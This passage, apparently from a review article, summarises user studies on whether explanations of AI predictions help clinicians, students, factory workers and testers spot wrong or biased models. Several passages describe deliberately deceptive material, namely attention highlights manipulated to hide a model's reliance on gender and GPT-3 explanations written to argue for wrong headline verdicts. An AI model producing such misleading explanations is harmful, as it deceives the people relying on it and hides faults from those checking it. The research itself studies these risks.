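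People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed its wrong predictions more often (89.3% against 75.3%) and reported more trust than those who saw the least. Because the groups differed only in how much information they got, this is better evidence of harm than the bail study, though the participants were not experts. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised race or gender as a possible problem, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

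The design of a chart can have a similar but smaller effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly without machine-learning expertise, about a loan model that favoured men. In one experiment, one group saw a stripped-down explanation of a biased model, and another saw an explanation of the same model with extra plots that appeared when the user pointed at a feature. The second group perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although both groups understood individual predictions almost equally well.

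Clear explanations can also move trust in the right direction. In the same study, when Kaufman and colleagues used the same clear design to explain a biased model and a fairer one, people trusted the fairer model 0.44 standard deviations more. Neither the bail study nor the survey in which data scientists saw plots with rearranged feature names could test this.

Manipulating the explanation directly can mislead people more. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) used highlights that show how heavily a language model weights each word. People judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlights and none when they saw manipulated ones, although the models still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights only slightly less trustworthy than the originals.

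### Deceptive explanations written by language models

A language model can also write a fluent argument for a false answer, without necessarily describing how it reached that answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied how such arguments affected 589 people who rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3, an early language model.

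Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. This comparison separates the effect of the explanation from that of the wrong verdict, so it supports the claim that explanations made people worse at judging headlines. The researchers had selected the better explanations from a larger batch, so the result applies to fairly convincing ones.

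Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This finding is weaker because they had not planned the comparison, and because people who already lean towards the truth have less room to shift their beliefs when the AI agrees with them.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation did not support its conclusion than when it did. There was no clear difference for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. This looks like overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

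Knowledge seems to have helped more in *When AI Persuades*, a study of 205 people by Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026). When participants said they based their trust on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. When they said they relied on what they already knew, they trusted wrong answers clearly less than right ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better without one.

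### Defences tested on people

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave their remaining six students a tool for exploring several explanations of the bail model. A student could ask, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races and get rules organised by race. Only one of the six trusted the model afterwards.

Six people are too few to establish how well exploring the model works. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion who still trusted it, one in six, runs from below 1% to 64%. If half of all law students would still trust the model after exploring it, a group of six would include at most one of them about 11% of the time. The result does suggest that exploration is better than seeing only the misleading rules, but this defence depends on the tool answering questions about race accurately and on users thinking to ask them.

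Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations that argue both for and against an answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and assigned 25 people to each type of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
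|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support this. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was 6 points without an explanation, 21 points with the two-sided explanation, 21 points with the model's written reasoning, and 16 points with a one-sided argument. The two-sided explanation differed from the others in reducing acceptance of wrong answers, by about 7 points. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

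Users may not prefer the safer, two-sided argument either. They rated it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 72% of cases, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument. They gave these ratings even though a separate model had written both arguments after the answer was fixed.

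## Hospital clinicians given explanations of deliberately biased models

A larger experiment with hospital clinicians used explanations that clearly showed the model's fault, unlike the misleading rules in the bail study. Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by Sarah Jabbour, published it in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. US regulators had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it, and the team wanted to know whether this review protects patients from a biased model.

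### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine online descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each description gave the patient's symptoms, history, test results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause of each patient's respiratory failure.

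Each clinician assessed the first two patients without AI advice to set a baseline. The next six patients came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The ninth came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226 people).

The team trained one of the biased models to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a pneumonia score. It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) reproduces two of the heat maps. In one, from the standard model, the colour covers part of a lung in a patient who has pneumonia. In the other, from the biased model, it covers the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where X-rays show the low bone density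 associated with old age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a clinician needs no knowledge of machine learning to see that the bones are the wrong place to look. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in the second patient, who did not have it.

Jabbour told MDedge in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that the team considered these heat maps obvious and had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

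Clinicians got 73.0% of their diagnoses right without AI. The table shows the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model's help, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, which is to be expected when a model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80.

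With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore did not show that heat maps either reduced the harm from the biased model or added to it. At the top of the interval, heat maps would have recovered nearly two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and at the bottom they would have increased the loss by about a quarter. The result does not rule out some benefit, but one large enough to cancel the loss is very unlikely.

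Clinicians shown heat maps were slightly more accurate with both the standard and the biased model, though chance could explain either difference. This is also weak evidence against the idea that heat maps made clinicians more willing to accept whatever the AI predicted, which would have raised accuracy with the standard model but lowered it with the biased one.

The participants were young (median age 34) and answered a web survey instead of treating patients, but they do make treatment decisions on hospital wards. Clinicians who understood AI explanations better might have done better, and heat maps have helped specialists in other studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians working with AI, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) counted 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits for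 understanding or accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental load or encouraging overreliance.

Comparisons between explanation formats suggest that heat maps may be a poor way to expose AI errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each format. They trusted about half of the incorrect ones, and false diagnoses were most common with heat maps. Even with the best format, a box drawn around the suspicious area plus a written report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. However, because each format was tested with only one incorrect AI diagnosis, differences between formats may be due to differences between cases.

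The Radiological Society of North America describes a chest X-ray study that compared local explanations, which are about the image at hand, with global ones, which are about the model in general. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, so local explanations hurt accuracy slightly at most. Local explanations also led physicians to agree with the AI more often and after less thought.

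### Antidepressants and the wrong recommendation

An antidepressant choice is harder to check than an X-ray reading, because several drugs may be reasonable. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) studied 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios in random order. Five had no recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had an incorrect one. The researchers wrote the recommendations but told clinicians that each came from a different machine-learning model, so that they would not form a view of any one model's accuracy.

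Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Correct recommendations named a drug that scored 1, and incorrect ones named a drug that scored 0. In one scenario, the incorrect recommendation was to give venlafaxine to a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, against published guidelines. The patient's description included the warning sign, and four reasonable alternatives appeared below the recommendation on the same screen.

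Recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all;
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes;
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that contributed to the prediction;
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave experts' prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

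Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without any recommendation. Their scores with one were as follows.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across all four kinds, incorrect recommendations lowered clinicians' average score to 0.299. Correct ones raised it to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Across all scenarios with recommendations, clinicians scored 0.356, no better than on their own. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 0.667.

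Only one of the eight combinations differed clearly from the baseline: an incorrect recommendation with a feature-based explanation. This difference doesn't establish Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations can make overreliance worse, because the baseline had neither an explanation nor a recommendation. The relevant comparison is between the same incorrect recommendations with and without an explanation. Clinicians scored 0.298 when they saw no explanation and 0.262 when they saw the feature-based one, and the two intervals overlap widely. The experiment therefore shows that incorrect recommendations did harm, but it doesn't show that any explanation prevented that harm. It also leaves uncertain whether the feature-based explanation added to it.

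Clinicians' confidence in their own decisions barely changed. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 without a recommendation and 3.62 with an incorrect one, even though their scores had fallen by about a sixth. It was also 3.67 with the feature-based explanation, where they did worst. They rated incorrect recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), so they had some sense that the incorrect ones were worse.

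Jacobs and colleagues also asked how familiar the clinicians were with machine learning. Those who answered "not at all" chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who answered "extremely" chose it 5% of the time. The second group's scepticism did not make them better prescribers, as greater familiarity went with lower scores (r = −0.188) and higher confidence (r = 0.129), though both correlations are weak. The 5% figure is also suspiciously close to the rate expected from picking at random from 24 drugs. The researchers recruited participants through social media and paid them with gift cards, so careless answers may account for some of the pattern.

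### When a language model argues for the wrong diagnosis

Language models can give clinicians an argument in medical terms, which is more informative than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent experiment on such arguments. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned each radiologist to a group with no AI help or to one of three groups that saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, with its mistakes left in.

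The standard output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second format listed five possible diagnoses in ranked order, each with a short justification, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
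| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than zero.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with the standard output (last column), which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that the reasoning helps physicians to spot errors. The reasoning group seems to have done better because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it had to reason step by step, and because the radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. An analysis that adjusted for the correctness of GPT-4's output still favoured the reasoning format, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were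 wrong.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list, however, followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the standard output. Because the formats were assigned at random, this is the strongest sign in any of these clinical experiments that an explanation made experts worse at handling bad advice. But GPT-4 failed on different cases in different formats, and some of its errors may have been more convincing than others. The step-by-step figure rests on only four cases.

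When GPT-4 gave radiologists the right diagnosis with faulty step-by-step reasoning, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. Following it was the right decision, but this suggests that they were judging the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

A wrong AI diagnosis may be more dangerous when the explanation for it is good than when it is bad. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) reports a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases with suggestions from ChatGPT models. In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, which is uncommon. The model suggested a synovial sarcoma and supported this with a detailed description of the tumour's location and appearance on the scan. Song's team rated the quality of the rationale four out of five, and four of the five readers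 accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Readers were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when the rationales were better, with an odds ratio of 1.71, which would raise a 40% chance of acceptance to 53%. They were also less likely to reject correct suggestions. Expertise was associated with less acceptance of wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower a 40% chance to about 26%. Song's team did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so better rationales may have gone with more acceptance of wrong suggestions partly because plausible mistakes are easier to argue for.

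Cited sources can persuade physicians in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians using an assistant that answered questions and cited medical texts. The physicians answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the assistant's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

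This gap is large, but it does not show that citations caused the switch. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more favorably, and nobody in the study saw the assistant's answers without citations.

### Why clinicians missed the signs

Jabbour explains the heat-map result by arguing that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it is meant to communicate. Someone may see colour on the spine without concluding that the model is measuring age. This is plausible, but comparing diagnoses with and without heat maps cannot test it. Researchers could test it directly by asking clinicians what the coloured bones implied about the model, or by teaching half of them to read such maps beforehand.

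The clinicians in the Michigan study may have barely looked at the explanations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) offers some evidence for this from a physical simulation of an intensive-care unit. Physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones and stopped the unsafe ones more often, though not always. But they paid no more visual attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which suggests they did not use them to find out what was wrong. The simulation used different explanations and a different task from the Michigan study, so it only makes inattention there a reasonable suspicion.

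In their antidepressant study, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanation misled people because it was simple, citing earlier research in which people found simpler explanations more probable. But the feature-based and heuristic-based explanations differed in content as well as length, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of simplicity. The study also included a placebo explanation, which tests whether any explanation reassures people regardless of its content. When recommendations were incorrect, clinicians scored about the same with the placebo (0.311) as with no explanation (0.298), which doesn't support that idea.

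Spitzer and colleagues think that the list of five diagnoses looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering anything else. They draw on older research in which people judged diagrams of possible faults, and longer lists seemed more complete. Their own experiment used only one list length, so this explanation is also untested. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a compatible result in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. They showed 28 physicians a model's ten suggestions for a rare blood disease and then its reasoning. When the right disease was missing from the list, the physicians' final diagnosis was often no better than their first, or was worse, even though they had read the reasoning.

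A simpler possibility is that seeing a wrong prediction may be enough to mislead a clinician, through what researchers call automation bias. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them. Their 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions as plain scores.

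For a second group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They used the known diagnoses to find the errors, so this filter caught all of them, which no real filter could do. It still only partly restored accuracy, and clinicians left more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI. Before starting, everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

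## Specialists whose work improved, or did not change, with explanations

Heat maps made no clear difference to the hospital clinicians in the Michigan study, but they helped specialists in two randomized experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, so the comparison isolates the heat map's effect.

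### Inspecting circuit boards and chest X-rays

The 48 factory workers came from a Siemens plant in Switzerland and had nearly 14 years' experience on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. The 113 US radiologists, who were similarly experienced, had the same time to judge 50 X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The AI scored each image from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 counted as a warning. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often. It misjudged five boards and five X-rays, and the researchers planted none of these errors.

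Most of the boards and X-rays were normal, so Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of normal items people passed and the share of abnormal items they caught. Someone who approved everything would score 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat maps | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
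| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher with heat maps among the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points higher among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). With or without heat maps, workers spent about 5 seconds on each board and radiologists about 10 seconds on each X-ray.

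Workers who saw only the score found 82% of the defects, although the AI had flagged 93% of them. They may have approved some boards despite a warning because they could not see anything wrong. A heat map would help with this by marking the suspicious area. Of the 26 workers who had heat maps, 19 did better than the AI alone.

Most of the improvement came from workers accepting correct predictions that they would otherwise have rejected. The averages imply that a worker without heat maps wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 of the 195 boards it judged correctly, compared with about three for a worker with heat maps. On the five boards the AI got wrong, heat maps prevented only about half a mistake per worker. Workers with heat maps followed the AI's wrong predictions in 4 of 130 judgements, compared with 15 of 110 without them. This is rare direct evidence that an explanation helped experts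 resist bad advice, though it comes from only five boards and most workers spotted the errors anyway.

The radiologists benefited in a different way, by raising fewer false alarms with heat maps, about 10 instead of 14 on the 43 X-rays without a lesion. They found the same share of lesions with and without the maps. They also followed the AI's wrong predictions slightly more often with heat maps (49.2% against 42.3%). Chance could explain this difference, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it does not suggest that the maps helped them catch its mistakes.

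Even with heat maps, radiologists made about ten or eleven mistakes each, while accepting every AI prediction would have led to five. But two of those five would have been missed lesions, whereas the radiologists missed fewer than one each on average. A hospital that worries most about missed cancers might reasonably prefer the radiologists' pattern of errors.

### Grading brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, a grade IV tumour, from similar grade II or III tumours on 25 brain MRI scans. For each scan, the surgeons first answered alone. They could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map.

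Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The 0.8-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%.

After seeing the AI's prediction, the surgeons changed 44 of their 759 answers, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the heat map, they changed only 13, nine for the better and four for the worse. The AI was wrong in 89 of the 759 decisions. Surgeons were right in 50 of these before they saw its prediction, in 42 after they saw it, and in 43 after they saw the heat map.

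The heat maps did not protect the surgeons from wrong advice, though the study's design may exaggerate this failure. The surgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the map, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. Many surgeons also had little interest in the maps. Before each one appeared, they reported whether they wanted to see an explanation, and about two thirds of them said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want one when the AI disagreed with them.

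The surgeons' comments suggest why the maps changed so few answers. One wondered whether a marked patch showed dead tissue at the core of the tumour, then noticed that a larger area of dead tissue was unmarked. Others could not tell why colour appeared outside the tumour. They could see where the model had found something important, but not what it had found or how that related to the grade. The maps also did not seem to increase the surgeons' trust in the AI, which averaged 6.7 out of 10 after they saw its accuracy figures and 6.6 after they had used it with explanations.

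### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used a model that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of its ultrasound image with parts of images from the training data. For example, if the head looks like that of a known 30-week fetus, the fetus is probably about 30 weeks old. The explanations showed these comparisons. Because the model uses the comparisons to make its predictions, they are not post-hoc explanations in the strict sense.

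Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) estimated fetal age from 65 images of fetal heads. They did this three times, at least a day apart: alone, with the model's estimate, and with both the estimate and its explanation.

| | Alone | With estimate | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
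| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the model's estimate reduced the clinicians' average error by about eight days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had simply adopted its estimates.

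Explanations had no clear effect on reliance. On average, clinicians moved their estimates 65% of the way towards the model's without an explanation and 71% with one. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but chance could explain both changes.

Clinicians' confidence rose by 0.06 points on the five-point scale when they saw explanations. The increase was statistically significant, but accuracy did not clearly improve, which resembles overconfidence. However, everyone saw the explanations on their third pass through the images, so practice may account for the change. Nicolson and colleagues also found that clinicians who called the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings after seeing them. This looks more like clinicians trying to separate easy images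 from hard ones than becoming more certain in general.

Individual responses varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. That person said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

Four of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations, two of them by only about a day. Changes that small mean little, because errors also shifted by up to a day for two clinicians who agreed with the model on every image in both stages. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Nothing the researchers measured beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit, though only a very strong pattern could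 have shown up in a sample of ten.

### Whether a useful explanation must describe the model

Critics object that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a model reaches its output, so they may reassure users without improving their understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong to some extent, because a completely faithful one would be the same as the model and nobody would need the original.

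Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Doctors rely on explanations from colleagues, even though people often cannot describe the process behind their own judgements, and scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. Similarly, the philosophers argue, an inexact explanation can help a clinician predict how a system will respond to different inputs, justify a decision, and tell right outputs from wrong ones. They concede that explanations can encourage overreliance and may not reveal spurious correlations. To reduce overreliance, they suggest having users make their own judgement first or wait thirty seconds before seeing the AI's advice.

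In the factory experiment, for example, a heat map could mark a component fitted the wrong way round, and the worker could see the mistake on the board. Rejecting the board would then be sound even if the model's low score came from something else.

The evidence from medicine is weaker than Hatherley and colleagues suggest. They cite the 4.7-point gain among radiologists and attribute it to experts following right predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often. But the sentence they quote comes directly after a result about factory workers, and the radiologists did not overrule wrong predictions more often, though they did follow right ones more often. The gap between how often radiologists followed right and wrong predictions was 30 points without heat maps and 33 with them. Among the factory workers, it widened from 80 points to about 95. Heat maps made the radiologists more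 accurate but barely better at telling good advice from bad.

The comparison with human colleagues does not supply the missing evidence, because even if doctors rely on one another's explanations, that does not show that the explanations help them notice when a colleague is wrong.

Faithful explanations are not always useful either. Jin and colleagues chose their heat-map method from 16 candidates because it best reflected what the model used, and Nicolson and colleagues showed clinicians comparisons that the model actually made. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy.

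Faithfulness matters more when people have to judge the model itself. A worker can tell whether a board is defective by looking at it, but the law students in the bail study could not have learned from a defendant's record whether the model used race. They needed an accurate account of the model. The defence works best for explanations that direct people to evidence about the case in front of them, and is weak when someone is deciding whether a model is fit to use.

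### What the successful cases had in common

The heat maps were unusually easy for the factory workers to check. The AI had learned only from photographs of faultless boards, and the maps coloured the areas that differed from them. Workers also saw a photograph of a faultless board on screen, so they could compare it with the coloured areas. This comparison took little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as among the workers.

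Radiologists can also inspect a marked spot for a lesion, but they have no faultless picture of the same patient to compare it with. The neurosurgeons had a harder problem, because knowing which part of a tumour influenced the model's output was not enough to determine the tumour's grade. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head and are not trained to judge it by eye, so they had little basis for deciding whether a resemblance to another image meant anything. These differences fit the theory that explanations help when they make advice easier to check, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

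In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2024) tracked eye movements and found that people with explanations spent less time searching the mould outside the marked area, and so looked at the fault less often. An inspector who trusts the marked area may stop looking too soon.

The kind of mistake the AI makes should therefore matter. A worker can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and finding nothing wrong, but when the AI misses a defect, the map may mark nothing useful, and the worker has to search the whole board. In each experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the AI made three false alarms and missed two defects. They do not report how people handled each kind of error, so the factory workers' success with wrong predictions may not extend to missed defects.

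Results in the wider literature look more like the radiologists' than the factory workers'. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps and found that the maps often made no difference to performance or made it worse. They usually helped people judge the image only when the AI was right, and helped them judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output, only when it was wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. It linked heat maps and similar methods more clearly to better opinions of the AI than to better decisions, and described the evidence as methodologically fragile.

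Finally, the successful experiments used good models with a few scattered errors, whereas the Michigan researchers deliberately gave clinicians models with a consistent bias. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased predictions may have reduced trust in the AI overall, which would explain why heat maps helped less in the Michigan study. Neither team tested this. Natural errors are more realistic than planted ones, but a good model makes few of them, and five boards and five X-rays are a small sample of the ways an AI can fail. Senoner and colleagues did not test a flawed model, so their results cannot show whether the inspectors who used heat maps well would have recognised one.

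## Practitioners using explanations to look for unknown model defects

Before a company releases a model, a tester has to decide whether it is fit to use, usually without knowing what defects it might have. The tester can't judge this from a single case and has to infer the model's general behavior from a few examples. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave this task to 54 people recruited through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning.

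The participants played quality testers at a company that sells models for recognising animals. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breed for each, and a heat map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. Unlike the questions in the census exercise, this question did not suggest a particular fault, although one of the reasons offered was that the heat map had highlighted an unexpected part of the picture.

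### Four ways to break a dog classifier

Participants judged a sound model and four faulty set-ups:

- **Mislabelled data:** the researchers randomised all the breed labels in the training data.
- **Spurious signal:** each breed had its own background in the training pictures, such as a waterfall for Saint Bernards, so the model could learn the background instead of the dog.
- **Re-initialised weights:** the researchers replaced the trained values in the model's last layer with random ones, as a software bug might.
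- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the sound model had to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants rejected the model in three of these cases, but mainly because it named the wrong breeds. They rarely cited the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be specific to dogs, since people can't check a model's answers as easily in a subject they know nothing about.

The model with the spurious signal was a better test of the heat maps because participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so the model could predict the right breed from the background instead of the dog. The table gives average ratings for three kinds of heat map. Gradient maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the picture, and Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real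 one.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. With every kind of map, most participants said the map had not highlighted what they expected. Some still recommended the faulty model, and Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants rejected it less firmly than the others. But these ratings are among the better evidence that people can use a heat map to notice a model's fault without being told what it is. The evidence would be stronger if another group had judged the models without maps, because dogs pasted in front of waterfalls might look suspicious anyway.

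Integrated Gradients did not help participants in this way. Those who used it rated the sound model about a point lower than users of the other maps did, and no higher than the faulty one, so the explanation led them to wrongly doubt the sound model.

The mislabelled model was also easier to catch than most real ones would be. In a separate test without participants, the researchers flipped only 10% of the labels in a task of telling birds from dogs. The resulting model was still right on 88% of test pictures, so a tester would have had little reason to suspect it from its answers. Its heat maps would not have helped much either, because for mislabelled pictures they looked very similar to those from a model trained on the correct labels, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a similarity index where 1 means identical.

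The heat maps from some methods also barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, so these methods could produce a reasonable-looking map for a broken model. Others have since applied the same check to sparse autoencoders.

### A hospital tag that predicts bone age

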